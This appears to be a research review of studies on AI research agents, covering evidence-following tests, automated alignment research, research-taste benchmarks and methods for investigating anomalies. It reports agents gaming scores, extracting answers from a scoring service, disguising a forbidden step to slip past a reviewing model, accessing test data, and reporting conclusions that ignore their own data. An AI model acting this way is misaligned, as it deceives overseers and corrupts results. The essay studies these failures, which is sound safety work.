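One question asked which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. Claude Opus 5.5 gave it in all three of its runs on every version of the data:

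| Version | Edit | Answer the data support | Claude Opus 5.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Harmless change | Cells and genes reordered, donors renamed | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1 |
| Evidence reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | PECAM1 |

After the deletion, Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left". A benchmark that checks only the final answer would mark PECAM1 correct.

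Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that pass three tests. The agent must answer correctly on the original data. When the evidence is removed, it must change its answer or say the data are inconclusive. When the evidence points to another option, it must choose that option. The harmless version is a separate control. Claude agents gave the same answer on it 98 per cent of the time, so random variation does not explain the other changes.

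| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (using Claude Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

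The three Claude models averaged 95 per cent accuracy but only 41 per cent evidence-grounded accuracy. They could answer 83 per cent of the questions without opening a data file. When Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the agents said in 35 per cent of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84 per cent of those runs.

The agents failed to act on what they noticed partly because the question format required them to pick one of the options. Much of this failure disappeared when Zhang and Li repeated the test with an extra option stating that the data were insufficient. Agents never chose that option when the data were intact. When the evidence was withdrawn, they chose it in 57 per cent of runs, and the credit they received for the original answer fell from 77 to 31 per cent.

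When the evidence was reversed, the data supported one of the listed options, so the format cannot explain the failures there. The Claude agents chose that option in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

### Why hiding the gene names helped

An agent could fail to follow reversed evidence because it cannot analyse the data, or because it gives more weight to what it already knows. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data with a meaningless code. The measurements stayed the same, but the agent could no longer recall what a gene does from its name.

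| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Hiding the names barely changed accuracy on the original data, so the agents had been able to analyse the data all along. With little prior knowledge to recall, they followed the reversed evidence almost every time. Both GPT models changed in the same way. Hiding the names also removes other clues about meaning, so competition from prior knowledge is probably most of the explanation but may not be all of it.

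By Bayes's rule, a strong enough prior can outweigh the data. If an agent considers PECAM1 1,000 times as likely as PAX7 to be the right gene, and the edited data favour PAX7 by 100 to 1, PECAM1 is still 10 times as likely. If the names are hidden, the agent starts with even odds, and the same data make PAX7 100 times as likely as PECAM1.

Keeping the familiar answer can therefore be reasonable. In one reversed dataset, a gene known to be active in the eye's rod cells appeared to be most active in the cones. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. It was right about the column, because Zhang and Li had moved the values. In Duhem's terms, it rejected an auxiliary assumption and kept the theory.

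Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so a reader of the report would not have known that the data disagreed with that answer. An agent that suspects its data only when they contradict the expected answer will also explain away real exceptions. A more useful agent would report both the measurement and its reason for doubting it, so that someone could check the file.

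Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, tested AI agents in simulated physics with altered force laws. In one trial, a Claude Code agent's fit showed drag growing with speed to the power of about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6, but the agent reported linear drag because it was simpler. With altered gravity, agents recovered the unfamiliar exponent in four of five trials. One rejected Newton's law because the orbit's closest point kept shifting, the kind of evidence that had led Hall to alter the exponent for Mercury. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and just two used the familiar laws, so the results cannot show how often familiarity misleads an agent.

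Models can also overreact to new data. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol experimental results one at a time. After each result, the model estimated the probability of a hypothesis, such as that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but too far. A move from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by four, and the hypotheses were not true often enough to justify moves that large.

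This fits Zhang and Li's results if the main difference is how much the model has already learned about the subject. Few models will have a strong prior about a particular combination of drug, gene and cell line, but most will have one about the textbook marker for a common cell type. Making agents more responsive to evidence on every question could therefore improve their answers to familiar questions and make them worse on obscure ones. Igoe and colleagues had more success training a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, after which its updates were close to the right size.

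### When another model grades the trace

Several of these figures depend on how a language model interpreted what an agent did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces for Ríos-García and colleagues, including traces of its own runs. Its labels matched human experts' labels 95.7 per cent of the time, but the comparison covered only 25 traces. Overall agreement can also be high even when the labels often disagree on an uncommon pattern, such as revising a belief after a refutation.

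The 82.5 per cent from Fei and colleagues needs more caution. Their judge, an agent that could open the run's files, agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the 82.5 per cent comes from their labels for self-review problems, which they describe as less reliable than the rest. An automatic checker also sent the judge's analysis back if it lacked depth, which could have encouraged the judge to find more faults (it found about 16 per run).

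Shin used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, although he was also testing both. Removing Haiku's verdicts on its own answers left the main results unchanged. Judging whether a report mentions a collapsed lung is also much easier than judging whether an agent ignored evidence.

Zhang and Li tested the judges by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original answer and asking it to score runs on reversed data, without telling it that the files had been edited. In comparisons between a run that had followed the data and one that had ignored them, Claude preferred the first only 12 per cent of the time, and a GPT-5.6-Sol judge did so 10 per cent of the time. After the researchers told the judges that matching the reference answer was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, the figures rose to 83 and 73 per cent. Because judges from two different companies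 had made the same mistake, agreement between them would not have shown that their scores were right.

Even a perfect judge could not tell from one trace whether an agent's answer depended on a result. The agent may use the result without mentioning it, or discuss it at length and then answer from memory. Zhang and Li point out that two agents could produce identical traces on the original data and still respond differently when the data change. Running the agents again on edited data reveals the difference, and a simple program can check whether the chosen option changed. The method is laborious, since Zhang and Li had to build and verify each edit by hand.

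## Agents that do alignment research and the choice of problems

Researchers chose the questions that Zhang and Li's agents answered and prepared the data files they used. Agents now also carry out longer pieces of alignment research, in which they devise methods, run experiments and decide what to try next. People still choose the problem and how to score the results, so success on these projects doesn't show that an agent would find a problem nobody had given it.

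AI companies already hand much of their research work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Checking a training run is similar to watching for anomalies, but the 79 per cent is the share of checks completed, not the share of unexpected faults caught.

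### From 0.23 to 0.97 on a problem that people had set

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open problem in alignment research, which is how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The problem resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a 4-billion-parameter model to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, using imperfect labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

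The score was the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*),

where *W* is the weak model's performance, *S* is that of the strong model trained with the agent's method, and *C* is that of the strong model trained on correct labels. If the three models judge 60, 75 and 80 per cent of the pairs correctly, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a cost of about $18,000.

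The 0.97 probably overstates the progress, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and so select whatever happened to suit the test questions. The best method still worked when the team applied it to mathematics and coding data, but a second method failed on coding. A third method improved a production model's results by half a point, which was within the noise.

The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. Some trained many versions from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others exploited accidental patterns in the data or used the scoring service to work out correct answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these methods. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

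People, not the agents, chose the problem. They also built the datasets, defined the score and worked out which high scores were real. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, understated this work when it called the choice of research directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".

### Ten failures named in advance

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and then saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

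For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero. The agents also had to preserve the model's general abilities and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

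For each failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early test on a production-scale model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If a noisy test scores 150 equally good methods, the top score exceeds the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise on average.

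Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the model that reviewed their plans. The true rate could be higher, because the monitoring system may have missed some cases.

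Before each run, the agent writes a short paper explaining its method, and the system freezes the text so that the agent can't adjust the explanation to fit the result. This safeguard resembles good laboratory practice, but the paper doesn't have to predict the outcome, so a reader can't tell whether the result surprised the agent.

The researchers named all ten failures and chose the benchmarks before the agents started. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark. Nobody could have asked an agent to reduce emergent misalignment, for example, before Betley's team discovered it. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a test, but someone would first have to notice that the transcripts were odd.

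### Measuring research taste

AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, and a proof can be checked. A researcher with a strange result often has no precise question yet and has to decide whether it is worth formulating one. Researchers call skill at making such decisions research taste.

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, divides taste into two abilities and distinguishes the remedies for a weakness in each. Generative taste is the rate at which a system proposes novel work before it sees any score. Evaluative taste is how closely the score it uses matches the true quality of the work. Wen's agents had a problem with evaluative taste when they found ways to raise the score without improving the method.

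*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results when given a problem. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same second model wrote the code in every run, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each of the eight machine-learning tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one processor, and at least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions.

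The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about one-thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

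The speed did not come from new ideas. A language model classified 540 of the final submissions by how they related to published methods and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the tasks may not have needed one.

Two other findings relate more directly to anomalies. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it often couldn't tell a real effect from noise. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but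 the confidence interval included 1, which would mean no improvement.

Every task had a clear score. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a variant in which they did not tell the model how they would score its work. In that variant, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although neither drop was statistically significant. The test did not cover choosing a problem.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

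*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left more of the choice to the agent. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing and worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team. Each time, they proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, and three language models judged the results.

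The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Only about 5 per cent of the experiments that ran opened a new direction.

The agents were less good at choosing among their proposals:

| How the agent's first choice compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Matched the experiment that the judges valued most | 38% of the time |
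| Expected from a random pick | 20% |
| Advantage over the experiment the agent wrote down first | 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15) |

Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank their experiments in roughly that order. They also favoured experiments that were likely to come out as they predicted. This is a poor way to find anomalies, because half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold were informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis.

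Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments passed for the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals did about as well, so the agents' own search of the literature and code had not measurably improved their forecasts.

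The ranking did not determine which experiments ran, so an agent with a limited budget might have chosen more carefully. The study also had no human comparison, and the judges saw the outcomes before rating the experiments.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had eight models read about a research project and choose between a next step that its authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. The models saw each pair of options twice, once in each order. They chose the recommended step both times in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, where random choice would give 25 per cent. They chose the alternative both times in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent.

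Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' recommendation as the correct answer. In a small pilot, ten people saw each pair in only one order and preferred the authors' recommendation in 61 per cent of their choices. The study measures whether models share researchers' preferences. Nobody yet knows which option would have led to better research.

### Explaining a puzzling observation

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from observations that had surprised specialists. In one of its 26 tasks, several models of turbulence in a fusion reactor predict different power outputs under the same conditions. An agent has four hours and a simulator to find out why. The benchmark measures how well the agent's explanation predicts new data and how many scientific questions it helps to answer.

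| | Predictive accuracy | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The agents nearly matched human scientists at prediction but fell well behind at explanation. A correction can predict well without explaining why it works. Le Verrier's correction to Mercury's motion, for example, predicted the planet's transits but did not explain why the planet moved that way.

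The comparison favours the humans because their results come from existing research projects with no four-hour limit, and some of the questions come from insights in that research. When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance on two tasks, its explanations improved substantially. Part of the gap therefore came from not knowing what was worth explaining, a problem scientists also have when they face a new anomaly.

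Specialists who read the agents' logs found that, in the fusion task, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that a result might be a numerical artefact. It could have tested this by lowering a minimum value in the simulation, but it carried on without doing so. It failed in the same way as the agents that wrote critical reviews of their own work and then reported their conclusions unchanged.

Each of these studies supplied something that a researcher pursuing a new anomaly would have to find or decide alone:

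| Study | What the agents received | What it therefore did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A problem and a score | Choosing the problem and how to measure success |
| Chen and colleagues | A named failure and benchmarks for it | Noticing a failure that has no name |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and usually a score | Picking a problem worth solving |
| Kanke | A recent paper and its code | Finding a starting point, or spending a limited budget |
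| Trehan and Chopra | A project's results and two options | Proposing a direction |
| Geng and colleagues | A puzzling observation and a simulator | Recognising that the observation is puzzling |

Betley's discovery began before any of these starting points, when he asked a question his experiment did not require. An agent working to raise a fixed score would have had little reason to ask it.

### Errors that reviewers may not catch

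*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if agents take over more of these decisions, they could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

They argue that nobody can safely give an advanced model the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. There is no clear standard for judging how much those substitutes reveal about real behaviour, and people may misjudge it in consistent ways. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, training will remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the others.

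Developers can also become overconfident when they combine results that are not independent. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a hidden objective. Ten experiments each give a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the experiments are independent, the odds against scheming become 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption and would always agree with each other, they count as one experiment. The odds are then only 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the model is scheming.

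Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses, but reply that science usually corrects its mistakes through later work. Physicists corrected OPERA's timing error within months, and it harmed nobody. But researchers might find an error in a safety assessment only after a company has released a dangerous model.

Limiting automation to work with clear measures, as Chen and colleagues did, still leaves people with the hard judgement of whether the measures are the right ones. A better reply is that reviewers will be able to get help. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every step, together with audit agents that can search the record and rerun analyses. They planted errors in the system's claims, and an audit agent found them with an F1 score of 96.5 per cent (both missed errors and false alarms lower the score).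 When people reviewed the work, the share of their reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high with an audit agent as with only the paper and code.

The audit agents also found a real error. The system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The researchers returned to an earlier saved state, blocked the access and repeated the affected work.

This is good evidence that many errors are hard to catch only because people lack the time to read the record, but weaker evidence about the errors that most concern Bowkis and colleagues. An auditor can check a planted false claim against the data, but no saved file shows whether an honesty test predicts how a model will behave when the stakes are high. To study that harder case, they suggest giving agents finished research projects too recent to have appeared in their training data, and having one team hide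 errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them.

### Do many copies give independent opinions?

A developer can run a thousand copies of a model and ask each to check the same result. How much the extra copies help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* equally accurate estimates is only as precise as the average of

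*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, ten copies are worth about 1.8 independent reviewers, and no number of copies is worth more than two. Copies can still catch random slips, which have little correlation. They are much less useful against a false belief that they all acquired in training.

Agents running on the same model tend to have the same ideas. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to reduce sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used one basic technique. For power seeking, 95 per cent used another. Both techniques were prominent in the published literature. This convergence may be reasonable, because the techniques worked, and agents working on two other failures switched techniques when another performed better. But the agents would have been unlikely to try a good method from outside the familiar literature.

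Using different models has limited benefits. In Kanke's study, four large models from two companies each read a paper on faster text generation, alone and as a team. In all eight attempts, they listed the same experiment first, a check of an argument in the paper's appendix. When Kanke averaged the forecasts of six models, the result was more accurate than the proposing agents' forecasts but no more accurate than the best single model's.

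Trehan and Chopra's figures allow a rough test of whether models choose independently. On average, a model consistently preferred the alternative over the idea Trehan and Chopra recommended in 26 per cent of pairs. If models did this independently, two of them would do so on the same pair about 7 per cent of the time (0.26<sup>2</sup>). The observed figure was 15.6 per cent. Some of the overlap may be good judgement, since the alternative may sometimes have been the better idea. Zhang and Li's test of judges is clearer evidence of a shared error because it had a known answer, and models from two companies both preferred the runs that had ignored the data.

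Giving copies of an agent different starting points can lead them to try different approaches. Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, while those with distinct directions improved faster and ended with a higher score. Chen and colleagues saw no such benefit when they gave five agents different human ideas. They also tried accepting only methods that a language model rated as novel. For power seeking, the resulting method did much better in simulated conversations than the usual one, but for sycophancy it did worse.

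Keeping copies apart may not be enough. Limited communication helps in Zollman's model partly because the researchers start with different beliefs, but copies of one model start with much the same beliefs. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents achieved 23.3 per cent of the possible improvement on sycophancy when they could read one another's results in a forum, and 17.1 per cent without the forum. The researchers ran each version only once.

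## What the cases share, and how each mechanism could be built and tested in an agent

Running a thousand copies of an agent helps little if they all overlook the same things, so it matters which working habits developers build into each copy. The cases below suggest some habits to build in. Their times are approximate because each case has more than one reasonable start and end.

| Case | What researchers expected | Who noticed | What delayed recognition | What decided the matter | Time |
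|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsars | Flickering quasars, or interference | Jocelyn Bell | The source faded for weeks | A second telescope, then a second source | 6 months |
| Ozone hole | A slow loss, mostly at 40 km | Jonathan Shanklin; NASA's team | Data backlogs; a wrong South Pole reading | Comparison with a 27-year record | 19 months |
| Argon | Equal density for all nitrogen | Lord Rayleigh | He first suspected the wrong gas | Nitrogen from several unrelated chemicals | 2 to 3 years |
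| Uranus | An orbit that known planets explain | Alexis Bouvard | Doubts about old observations | Neptune appeared near the predicted place | 25 years |
| Mercury | An orbit that known planets explain | Urbain Le Verrier | An unseen planet had explained Uranus | General relativity gave the exact figure | 56 years |
| Ulcers | No bacteria in an acidic stomach | Robin Warren | Acid-reducing drugs healed most ulcers | Ulcers seldom returned once the bacteria were gone | 15 years |
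| Weber's waves (an error) | Waves far too weak to detect | Joseph Weber | Nobody had a confirmed signal to compare | Calibrated detectors found nothing | 6 years |
| OPERA's neutrinos (an error) | Nothing faster than light | The OPERA team | The fibre had worked when they measured it | New fibre measurements and other detectors | 9 months |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad behaviour only in code | Jan Betley | Bad answers were rare | Models that differed only in training data | Months |

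Repeating the original measurement rarely settled these cases. Researchers needed another telescope, gas from another source or a model trained on other data. The obstacle was often a routine step that nobody considered part of the question, such as the Perth laboratory's practice of discarding cultures after two days.

No single rule about what to believe fits all the cases. Trusting established theory was right for OPERA's neutrinos but wrong for ulcers. Marshall was right to persist against most specialists, and Weber was not. An unseen planet explained the anomaly in Uranus's orbit but not the one in Mercury's. Newcomers noticed some of the anomalies and leading experts noticed others. How long an anomaly took to resolve also depended heavily on the subject, since CERN could send another beam of neutrinos but nobody could experiment on Mercury.

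Eight procedures recur in the historical cases, and a researcher can follow them without knowing who will turn out to be right. The cases can only suggest that a procedure helps. To show that it does, we would have to test it on problems with known answers.

### Recording a prediction before the result

Before an experiment, an agent can record the result it expects and what would count against its hypothesis in a log that it cannot edit. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built such a log, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. An agent enters each hypothesis with a predicted observation and the probability that the hypothesis is true, which it can change only by attaching evidence. The agent can call a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. The log keeps every entry.

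Agents running on GPT-5.5 had to work out which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favours, and why. With the protocol, agents that had recorded evidence then updated a probability 78 per cent of the time. An agent that only made and revised plans spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and never stated an updated belief. In one run with the protocol, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18.

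The comparison is biased toward the protocol because only one of the agents had a tool for updating beliefs. It also measured how the agents worked, not how often they were right. That agent certified its own evidence, and every hypothesis that started with a confidence above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have judged those hypotheses well or may not have tested them severely enough. Hypotheses that combined earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

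To find out which, a tester could plant data that contradict a hypothesis the agent considers almost certain, and see whether the agent then assigns that hypothesis a lower probability. An agent could game a simpler test by predicting a range so wide that any result fits, so the score should reward narrow ranges that turn out to be right. The agent could also cheat by running the experiment privately before recording its prediction. Logging every attempt, including failures and retries, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends, would expose this.

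### Raw data and rejected results

Bell found pulsars by reading the raw charts, whereas an agent often sees only a summary statistic. Before analysing anything, the agent could open a random sample of the raw records and the most extreme ones. In alignment research, that means reading some of the conversations behind a model's score. King (2026) gives a laboratory example in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*: a log entry that a robot dispensed 100 microlitres is weaker evidence than the liquid's weight on a balance.

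A suitable test is to plant a flaw that leaves the summary unchanged, such as a block of duplicated conversations. The agent should earn credit for identifying the flaw, not for opening the files. The tester should change the type of flaw between runs.

Screening is often necessary, but the agent can keep whatever it screens out, along with the reason for excluding it and the experimental conditions. King proposes an "anomaly register" that links each unexplained observation to the models it challenges. If similar anomalies recur in independent settings, they may justify a new line of research. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a similar machine-readable record for null results, including the hypothesis, method, effect size and confidence interval. Nobody yet knows how much either proposal would help.

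An agent could search its register for patterns, as NASA's team did when the number of flagged ozone readings suddenly rose. A tester could check for this ability by planting an effect that looks like noise in any single experiment but keeps appearing under one condition. An agent could catch every such effect by registering everything, so the tester should count false alarms and limit how many entries the agent may escalate. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and discard good data. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, scores both whether an agent leaves sound data alone and how it handles defects.

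### Enlarging a discrepancy

Rayleigh changed the share of nitrogen that came from ammonia and found that the gap in weight grew. An agent studying emergent misalignment could similarly vary the share of insecure code in the training data. It would first predict how the rate of bad answers should change if the code is responsible, then compare the prediction with the result.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why a fixed threshold is a poor substitute. It describes a program that looks for a hidden product when the charge going into a simulated process does not match the charge coming out. A hidden product with 5 per cent of the charge produced an imbalance of 31 standard errors, but the program did not search for the product because its threshold was 6 per cent. The threshold was there because a miscalibrated instrument could also produce a 5 per cent gap. No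 threshold can separate two causes that produce the same gap, but changing the conditions might, because the causes may respond differently.

A simulated laboratory with a small hidden contaminant would test whether an agent can do this. The agent should be scored on whether it finds the factor that controls the gap. It could try many factors and report whichever happened to enlarge the gap, so it should have to predict the size of the change and confirm the prediction on new data. Even then, the cause may be an artefact, as it was at Parkes, where microwave ovens produced the signals.

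### Using an independent method

A second method is a useful check if it would fail for different reasons than the first. King notes that laboratories using the same defective software can all reproduce the same artefact. For an agent, an independent check might combine new data, separately written code and a different model as judge.

A tester could plant a bug in a shared component, such as the program that loads the data, and see whether the agent's second method avoids it. An agent that only rewrites the analysis will load the same faulty data and get the same wrong answer.

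An agent could also choose a check that almost nothing can fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an extreme example. Physicists often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and one test of such a description is whether the new variables' current values predict their future values. A description that sets everything to zero passes easily, because zero stays zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contained no information about any of them. It failed a second test every time, because that test required the description to preserve chosen measurements. Before relying on a check, an agent should therefore try it on something known to contain no information.

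### Listing the assumptions that could be at fault

King lists what could be responsible when a result conflicts with a prediction: the hypothesis, an auxiliary assumption, how the experiment was run, the instrument, the sample, the analysis, or a rare event. An agent can estimate a probability for each and start with the test that would rule out the most with the least effort. This will often be a check on the equipment rather than another test of the theory.

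The list should include an entry for "none of these". Suppose an agent considers two explanations equally likely at first, and the data have a probability of 0.001 under one and 0.0001 under the other. If it considers nothing else, it will become 91 per cent confident in the first, even though both explain the data badly. The list should also show when someone last checked each item. OPERA's list included the optical fibre, but the one-nanosecond uncertainty given for it was years out of date.

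King recommends benchmarks with drifting calibration, failed instruments and contaminated samples. A tester could record whether the agent's list of possible faults included the real one and how many checks the agent needed to find it. If listing the real fault were enough, an agent could score well with a long standard list, so the score should also take into account the probabilities the agent assigns. If a benchmark always uses the same few faults, agents may learn those and miss others.

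### Reserving effort for unlikely ideas

Agents that choose their own experiments tend to favour those likely to confirm their predictions. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that is rewarded when a result changes the model's belief in the hypothesis, using a measure based on Bayesian surprise. The system receives a dataset without a question, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it.

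The system measures the model's belief by asking it several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. Suppose the model answers "true" in 8 of 10 cases before and 1 of 10 after. The method adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so the initial belief is 9/12, or 0.75. It then pools both rounds of answers, which gives 10/22, or 0.45. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the result counts as a surprise. If the model had answered "true" four times in the second round, the belief would have ended at 0.59 and the result would not have counted.

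Each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones, forming a tree. The system chooses which branch to extend by calculating

surprise rate + *C* √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* the number of visits to its parent, and *C* sets how much the system explores. Suppose *N* is 100 and *C* is 1. A branch with 30 surprises in 60 visits scores 0.89, while a branch with no surprises in 4 visits scores 1.52, so the system tries the neglected branch. With *C* at zero it would stay with the successful one.

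Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets with GPT-4o, testing 500 hypotheses on each. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods, and about 67 per cent of them also surprised people with science degrees. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, only 11 per cent surprised people, so measuring the change in the model's beliefs worked much better than asking it what was surprising.

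The system measures surprise against GPT-4o's beliefs, which can be wrong. Coding errors can also produce surprises, although reviewers found the code valid for 98 per cent of the experiments they checked on one dataset. Chance is a greater worry, because testing 500 hypotheses on one dataset will turn up some misleading patterns, so the surprises need to be checked on new data.

A simpler approach is to reserve a tenth of the budget for ideas that the agent considers unlikely. One could test either approach in simulated worlds where an unlikely hypothesis is sometimes true, and count the discoveries the agent makes with each on the same budget. An agent could game the reserve by calling its favourite idea unlikely. Scoring the probabilities it assigns against the outcomes would discourage that.

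### Setting a stopping rule

Suppose an agent tests pure noise in five separate batches, with a 5 per cent false-positive rate each time, and stops at the first apparent effect. It will report an effect 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). Before it starts, it should therefore record its budget, the results that would make it stop and the checks it will complete whatever it finds.

King adds that stopping can be reasonable when further experiments would reveal little or something else matters more. An agent that stops for such a reason can record the anomaly in its register and return to it if new evidence appears.

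To test whether an agent knows when to stop investigating an anomaly, one could give it equal numbers of real effects and artefacts and measure how much of its budget it uses on each. A good agent should drop the artefacts sooner. The test should also include some ordinary-looking results in which two errors cancel out, to see whether the agent completes its checks. The easiest way for an agent to cheat is to rename an investigation when its budget runs out, so the system should track budget use by question, not project name.

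### What a second check adds

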